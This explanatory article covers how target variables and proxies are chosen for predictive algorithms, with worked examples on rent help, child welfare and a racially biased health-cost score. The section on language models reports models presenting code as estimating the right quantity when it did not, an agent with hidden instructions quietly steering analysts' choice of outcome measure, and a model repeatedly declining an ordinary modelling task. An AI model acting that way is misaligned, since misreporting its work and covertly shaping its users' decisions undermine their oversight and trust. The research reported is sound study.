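# Public consultation on what an algorithm should predict: problem framing, target variables and proxies

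## From a policy goal to a target variable

Hospitals, courts and public agencies use predictive algorithms to help decide who gets scarce help and who gets extra attention. Such an algorithm uses an organisation's existing records about a person to produce a score, usually an estimate of how likely some future event is. Someone has to choose which event to predict before anyone can build the algorithm. Public consultation on what an algorithm should predict means asking people outside the project for their views on that choice, above all the people the system will make or inform decisions about. Staff, vendors and professional bodies also have a stake, but they are not the subjects of those decisions.

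Choosing a target variable is part of problem formulation, which means turning a broad goal into a specific question that data can answer, or concluding that no algorithm should answer it. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) illustrates this with hiring. An employer wants personable salespeople but has no measure of "personable", so it uses sales figures, which are easy to monitor. A "good" applicant is then defined as one with high predicted sales.

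### Rent help in an invented city

Suppose a city has money to pay off the rent arrears of only some of the tenants who apply. The council wants to keep people from losing their homes, so it cares about the risk that each applicant's household will lose its home if the city does nothing. No database records that risk. It is the construct, meaning what people care about but cannot observe directly.

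The city has court files that show whether a landlord asked a judge to evict a tenant, and shelter files that show who took a bed. Either event, within the next twelve months, could serve as the target variable (or label), the recorded outcome that analysts train the model to predict. Both are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the construct. The model's inputs, called features, include months of arrears, income and earlier court filings. The model learns from past tenants' records which features went with the outcome, then gives each new applicant a score. A rule turns scores into decisions, and here the rule is to pay for the three applicants with the highest scores.

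| Household | Chance of an eviction filing | Chance of a shelter stay |
|---|---|---|
| Couple with a written lease from a large landlord | 62% | 5% |
| Family of five with a written lease and relatives nearby | 55% | 8% |
| Man just out of hospital, written lease, no family in the city | 48% | 31% |
| Retired woman with a written lease and small arrears | 20% | 4% |
| Mother and child renting a room without a written lease | 6% | 27% |
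| Young man paying cash for a friend's sofa | 2% | 22% |

If the city predicts eviction filings, it helps the couple, the family of five and the man just out of hospital. If it predicts shelter stays, it helps the man just out of hospital, the mother and child, and the young man on the sofa. Only the man just out of hospital gets help either way, even if every percentage in the table is exactly right. Court files leave out the lodger whose landlord changes the locks, and shelter files leave out the family that moves in with relatives. More data will not settle whether a family of five in a grandmother's living room has "lost its home", because that depends on what the council meant.

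People with technical training make mistakes at this step. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, report a classroom exercise with 37 students who had all taken at least one earlier machine learning course. In the organ transplant team, some students described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, and others as predicting who *would* receive one at a given hospital. A model that predicts who would receive an organ reproduces the hospital's past choices. This is a case of decision dependency, in which earlier decisions shaped the recorded outcome.

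*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an early legal account of how such models can discriminate without anyone intending it, treats defining the target as a value judgement. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, says that there are many ways to define a good employee, "about which reasonable people will disagree", and that some may disadvantage legally protected groups more than others. It adds that designers can foresee some of these effects and must consider them from the outset to avoid them.

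The choice of target variable also matters legally. Under Title VII, the US federal ban on employment discrimination, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. An accurate model may well meet this test, because data mining is designed to find what predicts the target. But Barocas and Selbst argued that an employer could still be liable for careless problem specification if the trait it chose to predict had too little to do with the job.

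### When the proxy tracks need unevenly

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide that grew out of work with dozens of health care organisations, distinguishes the ideal target, which the decision-maker needs to know, from the actual target, which the model predicts. Label choice bias is the unequal treatment that results when the actual target tracks the ideal target differently for different groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found it far more common than the other bias they describe, in which a model has the right target but predicts it badly for some groups. Their main example of label choice bias is a family of algorithms that predicted health spending instead of health need.

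The condition can be put in symbols. Let $Y^*$ be true need, $Y$ the proxy and $G$ the group a person belongs to. Label choice bias is present if, at some level of need $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y^* = y,\, G = a] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y^* = y,\, G = b].$$

In words, among people with the same true need, the average value of the proxy differs between groups.

Suppose 1,000 older tenants and 1,000 tenants under 30 in the city are behind on rent, and 200 in each group will lose their homes without help. The older tenants mostly hold written leases, so landlords take 160 of those 200 to court. The younger ones mostly rent rooms informally, so landlords file against 40 and tell the other 160 to leave. Landlords file against nobody else. Let $Y^* = 1$ for a tenant who will lose the home without help and $Y = 1$ for a tenant who is taken to court. Among tenants with $Y^* = 1$, the average of $Y$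 is 0.8 for the older group and 0.2 for the younger. A model that predicts filings from age alone will score older tenants at 16% and younger ones at 4%, although the risk of losing the home is 20% in both groups.

An analyst who checks this model a year later will find that landlords filed against 160 older tenants and 40 younger ones, as the model predicted. The check passes because it compares the scores with the same proxy used to train the model. Passi and Barocas point out that when training and test data share a mislabelling, the data cannot show when the model is wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, therefore rate this mechanism as harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. To detect it, someone has to state the ideal target first and then compare the scores with that target.

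*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines label bias slightly differently, as a difference between groups in the probability that label and construct match, $P(Y^* = Y)$. This definition and the one based on averages can give different results. Suppose court files wrongly omit 100 tenants in one group of 1,000 and wrongly include 100 in another group of 1,000. The match rate is 90% in both, so there is no label bias by this definition, but the average label is too low in the first group and too high in the second. The definition based on averages is more useful for deciding who gets help because it reflects the direction of the errors.

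Li and colleagues also separate two faults that call for different repairs. A construct gap means that the label records something other than what was intended, as eviction filings do here. Label measurement bias means that the label records the right thing, but with more error for some people. For example, pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In the city, a mailed follow-up survey asking "are you still housed?" would close the construct gap, but it might still suffer from measurement bias if young tenants who had moved never received it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) acknowledges that some measurement bias is inevitable. It is most harmful when it skews the labels against a group that is already vulnerable.

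### Why deleting race or age does not repair the target

The city could try to fix this by removing age from the features. Suppose the only feature left is whether the tenant pays by bank transfer, which 90% of older tenants and 10% of younger ones do, and that within each age group, payment method is unrelated to filings or danger. The 1,000 tenants who pay by transfer then include 900 older and 100 younger people, and landlords file against 148 of them (16% of 900 plus 4% of 100). Landlords file against 52 of the 1,000 who pay in cash. The model now scores everyone who pays by transfer at 14.8% and everyone who pays in cash at 5.2%.

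With a cut-off at 10%, the city offers help to all tenants who pay by transfer. This help reaches 180 of the 200 older tenants who would have lost their homes, and 20 of the 200 younger ones. Payment method carries most of the information that age did. The city could keep deleting features until none correlated with age, but the scores might then barely differ between tenants, and the target would still be court filings.

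Keeping group membership in the model does not solve the problem either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. People who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. Compared with a better measure of diabetes, which also counted blood tests, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

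Deleting a feature does sometimes help, and Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out a condition under which it must. Let $Z$ be the feature in question and $X$ the others. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, and

$$\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y^*, Z \mid X) = -\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X),$$

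then a model without $Z$ predicts the true outcome at least as well as a model with it, measured by squared error, even though the model with $Z$ is better at predicting the proxy.

Landlords' filing habits illustrate the condition. Some landlords routinely file for eviction at the first missed payment. If two tenants each have one past filing and only one rents from such a landlord, that tenant's filing took less trouble to trigger. That tenant is therefore probably at lower risk of losing their home than the other, but is more likely to face a filing next year. Including the landlord's identity would make the prediction of filings more accurate and the prediction of lost homes less accurate.

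The analyst can estimate only one of the two signs from the city's data, that of the relation between the landlord and filings. The relation between the landlord and lost homes involves $Y^*$, which nobody has recorded, so the analyst must assume its sign or investigate. If the proxy were true need plus independent random error, the usual advice to include every available variable would hold.

A more direct fix is to change the target variable. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend retraining the algorithm on a variable closer to the ideal target, collecting new data if no such variable exists, and suspending the algorithm if neither works.

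### What the public could be asked

A city that wanted to consult its tenants could ask them at least five separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

1. *Should the city build the system?* Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, compare a model with what the organisation would do without it, which is often to rank people by category. They cite research on housing vouchers in which the priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, among them local ties, health needs and old ideas about the deserving poor. A model would replace that mix with one outcome. It would also cost money that could pay rent, and accurate prediction does not guarantee better results: an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects on students.

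2. *What goal should it serve?* Preventing homelessness and cutting the shelter bill are different goals. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount will attract each applicant. A $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student can become four smaller ones for richer students who will pay the rest. A university that sought the most diverse intake with a set graduation rate would have asked its data something else.

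3. *Which target should stand for the goal?* Here tenants may know more than analysts. A lodger can explain that landlords on a certain street never bother with the court.

4. *How should it weigh competing aims?* Decision-makers often care about things that the label leaves out, a problem that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses under the name "omitted payoffs bias". The household in most danger may lose its home even with help, while a smaller payment would have saved another. Some residents would give priority to children, and others to whoever has waited longest.

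5. *Where should the threshold sit?* In the example above, a cut-off of 5% in place of 10% would bring in every tenant who pays in cash and double the number of offers.

Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective function, the quantity it is designed to maximise. Being asked for an opinion is very different from having that power, and planners have had terms for the difference since the 1960s.

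### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) draws on US programmes for urban renewal and poverty relief, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on participation. It defines citizen participation as citizen power and ranks it on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, aim to "educate" or "cure" the participants. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. In partnership, the sixth rung, citizens negotiate with officials. In delegated power and citizen control, the top two, they hold most of the seats or run the programme.

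Arnstein called consultation on its own a "window-dressing ritual". At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked some 300 residents, who had played no part in drafting a grant proposal, to vote on its components by a show of hands. An observer compared asking who favoured a health clinic to asking who favours motherhood. Surveys could mislead too. Poor mothers repeatedly said in surveys that they wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein thought they might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was a possible option. Tenants who are offered only a choice between filings and shelter stays are in much the same position.

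Yet one of her examples shows consultation changing the problem to be solved. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education classes. Residents replied that the shopkeepers overcharged but also gave credit, offered advice and cashed welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to drop the classes and set up credit institutions instead. In the terms used for algorithms, residents on the fourth rung had corrected the problem formulation.

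Arnstein conceded that the ladder simplifies. Neither officials nor the poor are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the ladder omits obstacles such as racism among officials and the difficulty of organising a group that represents its neighbours. Writers on AI still use it. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users no higher than the informing or consultation rungs in most AI practice, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts many "participatory" projects, with their user surveys and one-off consultations, on the tokenistic middle rungs.

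Decisions about targets should distinguish between consultation, shared decisions and public scrutiny. In a consultation, the city asks tenants whether to predict eviction filings or shelter stays, then decides for itself. In a shared decision, tenants set, approve or can block the objective, which corresponds roughly to partnership and the rungs above it on Arnstein's ladder. Public scrutiny, in which researchers, journalists, patients or courts examine a system from outside, has no rung on the ladder because it needs no invitation. A tenants' union that obtains the city's documentation and compares the court filings with its own list of lockouts has no vote on the target, but it may be the first to notice whom the filings leave out.

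## How analysts and language models choose targets

An organisation can consult people about a target only if it knows when someone chooses it. Passi and Barocas observed such choices at a large US e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017, interviewing colleagues and taking notes. The company's data science team also served a subsidiary that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit, and sells these "leads" to car dealers.

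### How a car-finance target changed

CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some of the business staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. All agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. They decided to judge a lead by how likely a particular dealer was to finance the person, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.

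The data scientists ruled this out because CarCorp had too few records of dealers' decisions, which dealers had little incentive to share. They told the business staff to invest in collecting more records. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had, and turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' approvals. Federal law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The business staff asked whether machine learning could predict the rest.

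The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped, so one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist tried to reconcile them, the business analysts proposed predicting only whether a person's score was above 500, because market research and industry wisdom suggested that this greatly improved the chance of approval. Even then, many people were in the 476–525 range, which straddles 500, and the models did little better than chance. Free tax data by postcode did not help. A credit bureau sold data that might have helped, but the team could not tell without buying it and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

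By then a score above 500 stood for a dealer's approval, which stood for the person's ability to get finance, which stood for the quality of the lead. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The last change could have taken away some borrowers' chance of a loan. Matching would have sent most people to some dealer, whereas under the 500 rule CarCorp might never have passed on people with lower scores, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would also have reproduced any prejudice in dealers' past decisions, and the 500 rule might have introduced dealers to customers they usually turned away. Passi and Barocas do not say which is worse. The staff made the changes because of data availability, cost and business needs, and never explicitly debated the ethics of either version. No borrower took part in any discussion that the study describes.

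### What data scientists trade away

Data scientists elsewhere describe a process similar to CarCorp's. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, whom they recruited through their own professional networks. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees typically started with an outcome already in their data and adjusted it until it seemed good enough. Some swapped one outcome for another, as CarCorp did, or combined several. Others copied an earlier project. One interviewee working on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had done so.

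The analysts considered whether a target measured the intended concept (its validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, whether it would work at other sites, and how much data and effort it would require. Several set fixed minimums for predictive performance but were flexible about validity. One used a cut-off of 0.7 on a common accuracy measure, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, where guessing would score 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to set a fixed standard for performance because a single number can express it, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

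Some of these compromises served the people concerned. A data scientist on a maths tutoring platform accepted an imperfect measure partly because better data would have meant more tests and less time for lessons. Others had flaws that only users could reveal. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool adopted the standard accuracy measure from the research literature. The model that was more accurate by this measure turned out never to give the top mark, and some students wrote 30 to 60 drafts trying to get it. The five criteria did not include the students' or patients' own view of the target.

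### When past decisions shape the outcome

Even a reasonable proxy can mislead if earlier decisions changed the outcome it measures. At a child-welfare hotline, for example, workers decide which reports about children, known as referrals, to investigate. The agency wants to know how much danger each child would face if it did not step in. It cannot observe this directly, so it uses a new referral within six months as a proxy. But an investigation can lead to counselling and home visits that prevent the next referral. The figures below come from an invented agency.

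| | Children with earlier referrals | Children without |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated | 900 | 100 |
| New referral after an investigation | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| New referral without an investigation | 50 of 100 (50%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| New referral, all records | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

A model trained on all 2,000 records scores children with earlier referrals at 14% and the others at 20%. In this example of decision dependency, the first group's scores are low only because investigations helped those children, and an agency that followed the scores would stop investigating them.

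*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses real hotline records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers investigated about half of all referrals. The recorded rate of new referrals was 25%. Zhang and Coston estimate that it would have been about 30% if workers had investigated nobody and 20% if they had investigated everybody.

The problem and its repair can be written in symbols. Let $X$ be a child's recorded features, $T = 1$ if workers investigated and $T = 0$ if they did not, and $Y = 1$ if a new referral followed. Let $Y(0)$ be what would happen without an investigation and $Y(1)$ what would happen with one. The agency wants $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$, the expected outcome without intervention. A model trained on all records instead estimates

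$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \Pr(T=1 \mid X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid T=1, X] + \Pr(T=0 \mid X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T=0, X].$$

For children with earlier referrals, this is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.14$.

Nobody can observe $Y(0)$ for a child whom workers investigated. Under certain assumptions, however, similar children whom they did not investigate can supply the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T=0, X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0, X].$$

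The first equality requires *conditional ignorability*, which means that among children with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate is unrelated to what would happen without an investigation. The second requires *consistency*, which means that the recorded outcome for a child whom workers did not investigate is the outcome without an investigation. There must also be *overlap*, meaning that workers left some children with each combination of recorded features uninvestigated, and *no interference*, meaning that investigating one child does not change the outcome for another. This last condition could easily fail for siblings.

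If these conditions hold, the analyst can train the model only on the cases without an investigation. The scores become 50% for children with earlier referrals and 20% for those without, so the children with earlier referrals rank first. Another method weights each of these cases by $1/\Pr(T=0 \mid X)$. Each of the 100 uninvestigated children with earlier referrals then counts as ten, so their 50 new referrals become 500 out of 1,000, which is again 50%.

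Conditional ignorability may well fail. Suppose workers investigated when they heard fear in a caller's voice, which the form has no field for. The 100 children they did not investigate were then safer than the 900 they did. If 60% of the 900 would have had a new referral without an investigation, the true figure for all 1,000 is $0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 59\%$, not the estimated 50%. The analyst cannot detect the error from the records, which do not show what would have happened to the 900. Hotline workers and families could at least tell the analyst what the form leaves out.

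### Eleven language models and a missing instruction

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would allow for decision dependency, six of them in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a dataset, showed ten sample rows and asked for a predictive model in the programming language Python. There were three tasks, and in each the quantity of interest was an outcome without intervention:

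- new referrals without an investigation (child welfare);
- health costs without enrolment in a programme of extra care (health);
- earnings without job training (employment).

The researchers sent each of seven versions of the prompt 30 times per model and dataset. One gave no guidance beyond the basic task. Three explained in everyday language how the agency would use the predictions and how its decisions might affect outcomes, but differed in how fully they stated the target. The fifth gave the target and the ignorability assumption in formal notation, the sixth told the model to train only on untreated cases, and the seventh combined these two. Another language model graded the code without running it. In the main check on the September models, its verdict on the code matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 answers.

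The table gives the share of answers whose code estimated the right quantity. "Plain description" is the everyday-language prompt that left the target implicit.

| Prompt and models | Child welfare | Health | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, August models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance, September models | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description, August models | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description, September models | 100% | 99% | 99% |
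| Full instructions, August models | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full instructions, September models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could solve the problem once someone pointed it out. The plain description gave a strong hint by mentioning that outcomes might differ between children whom workers investigated and those they did not. Without a hint, performance depended heavily on the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote suitable code in all 30 employment answers but in only 7 of 30 child-welfare answers. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment data was in the models' training data, because it is a standard example in research on cause and effect. The 2% in health probably matters less than it seems to, because only about 0.9% of those patients were in the programme and including them would barely change most predictions. In the child-welfare data, by contrast, workers had investigated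 about half the cases.

Many answers described the problem in prose but did not address it in code. Without guidance, this happened in 57% of the September models' child-welfare answers, 40% of their health answers and 14% of their employment answers. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the text warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention, but an analyst who only ran the code would not see the warning. About 8% of the August models' answers to the three everyday-language prompts were wrongly presented as estimating the intended quantity, when the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it. This happened in 2 of the September models' 1,350 answers.

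The models often wrote correct code without stating the assumptions that justify it. When the prompt told them to train only on untreated cases, the August models named at least one assumption in 2% of their correct answers, and the September models did so in 21%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined 43 times to predict outcomes for individual children, citing concerns about ranking families. GPT-5 declined once, and none of the September models did. Zhang and Coston left the refusals out of their success rates, although deciding not to build a model is also a way of formulating the problem.

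Every prompt in the experiment named the column to predict, so the results do not show whether a language model would have chosen a good proxy. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that, in the health task, code that handled decision dependency perfectly would still predict costs instead of need.

### Analysts who adopt their agent's measure

In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had to choose an outcome measure for productivity, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options as crop yield per hectare and yield per operating cost. They also had to choose a comparison method, which farms to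 cover and how to weight them.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's German news article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. Zhang and Coston report a figure of 92% for the outcome measure alone. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

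Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself. The cooperative was fictional, so participants could not ask its farmers what they meant by productivity. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Their evidence that the agent directly swayed the final recommendation is weak, because the effect of 17 percentage points could be chance ($p = 0.069$). But in an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an agent can influence a policy recommendation through the choice of measure, without arguing for the policy.

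Expertise seems to help more with errors than with choosing a target. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals. Participants who delegated more of a data-science test to an agent completed more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work. Such checks can catch faulty code, but choosing to predict either yield per hectare or yield per operating cost is not an error.

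### What an outsider could inspect

If CarCorp had consulted borrowers at the start, the borrowers would have discussed what makes a good lead. Analysts chose the cut-off of 500 later, to make a colleague's data easier to handle. A consultation therefore has to reopen whenever the target changes. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train their own models, so they use public ones or buy from vendors. Consultation may also have to begin before an agency buys a model, because whoever built it may already have fixed the target.

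Passi and Barocas could reconstruct the changes at CarCorp because one of them worked on the team. Outsiders would need a written record of the goal, the outcomes the team considered, why it rejected some of them, and who approved each change. If a language model wrote the code, they would also need the prompts, since a few sentences in the prompt raised the September models' success in child welfare from 23% to 100%.

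They would also need the code, because the explanation may not match it. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to check which column the code treats as the outcome, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it generates predictions. Nobody has tested this advice in an agency. An outsider with the same files could make the same checks, but would learn only what the analyst chose. The analyst's explanation of that choice may leave out the agent's role.

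A transcript of the conversation with the agent would partly fill that gap. In the farming trial, it would have shown the agent arguing for one measure of productivity, but not the hidden instruction behind the argument. An agent's preferences can also come from its training. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of the subject. The agents most often reached a positive conclusion when the description matched beliefs they had expressed beforehand. Records of decisions rarely include such beliefs, but an outsider could check for their influence by running the same request with a different description or a different model.

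Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. If the agency published those notes, borrowers or families could see which alternatives the agent had not chosen and argue for one of them.

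## Health spending used to measure health need

Companies that sell algorithms to hospitals rarely show outsiders how their products work. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked with a large academic hospital and had one such algorithm's input data, scores and target variable, along with the patients' later bills and medical records. They could therefore check the scores against both the outcome the algorithm predicted and what the hospital wanted to know. No agreement limited what they could publish, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

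### How the hospital used the scores

The hospital ran a care management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. They cannot observe that benefit directly, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and try to predict need.

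Every patient received a score during the enrolment period. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified as candidates for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the primary care doctor received information from the patient's records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

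### Equal spending, unequal illness

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, later spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found little sign of racial bias.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At a given score, Black patients' test results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

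Black patients had lower health costs than equally ill White patients. The gap averaged $1,801 a year with the number of chronic conditions held constant, and $1,144 with the specific conditions held constant. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

In symbols, let $C$ be a patient's spending, $H$ the number of chronic conditions and $R$ the score. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost, which means that

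$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R = r,\ \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R = r,\ \text{White}].$$

Spending rises with illness, but it starts from a lower level for Black patients. They therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted spending, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R = r,\ \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R = r,\ \text{White}].$$

As a rough illustration, if each extra condition added $1,800 to a year's bills, a Black patient would need one more condition than a White patient to get the same score. This is label choice bias, which a more accurate forecast of spending would not have removed.

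Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the spending gap. Poverty makes it harder to use health care, even for people with insurance, because they may lack transport or be unable to leave a job or a child. Discrimination and distrust of doctors may also contribute. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

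### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate what the share would have been without the bias, the researchers simulated swapping patients. They compared the number of chronic conditions of a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it. If the Black patient had more, that patient took the White patient's place. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

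The simulation used conditions from the year the scores were meant to forecast, which no algorithm could know in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the gap, and a hospital that changed the target could not expect to reach that figure.

### Three targets, one set of patients

To compare targets, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The researchers excluded race from all three models, trained them in the same way on a random two-thirds of the data, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

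| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also lowered the group's share of total costs by 4.4 percentage points. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar, but a hospital that cared only about total spending would miss about a quarter of the spending that the cost model found. The two models did almost equally well at finding avoidable costs, which a care programme might be able to prevent.

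The cost target also failed many sick White patients. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the commercial score using synthetic records, released by the original team, that imitate the real ones. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35, compared with 1.36 observed. But for a third of the records, mostly those of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions. It predicted too many for nearly everyone else.

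The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. They were more likely to be in the group whose illness it underestimated (49% of their records, against 33% for White patients). Within that group, it underestimated their illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients' illness. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a new model on chronic conditions, they found no such gap within any group of similar patients, and only a small one overall.

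### What doctors corrected

Doctors could have corrected for bias in the scores, since they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but their p-value for this difference is 0.83, so it could easily be chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most health conditions within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

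The doctors' choices also did not favour the sickest patients in general. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% if people had been chosen at random within the bands and 7.6% if those with the worst predicted health had been enrolled. However, the doctors were not entirely free to choose, because eligibility also depended on factors such as the patient's clinic and whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

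### The manufacturer's test of a new target

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the manufacturer, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Optum and the product as Impact Pro. When the researchers sent Optum their results, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

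The researchers and the company then kept the same sample, features and training process, but replaced the target, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. In a test on existing records, the excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, as the original paper states. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives the reduction as 86%. The original paper describes an unpaid collaboration to build better health measures into a future version of the algorithm, but does not report that hospitals had started using it.

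In response to the study, New York's health and financial services departments wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company. They told it to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it, Fox 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

### The case for predicting cost

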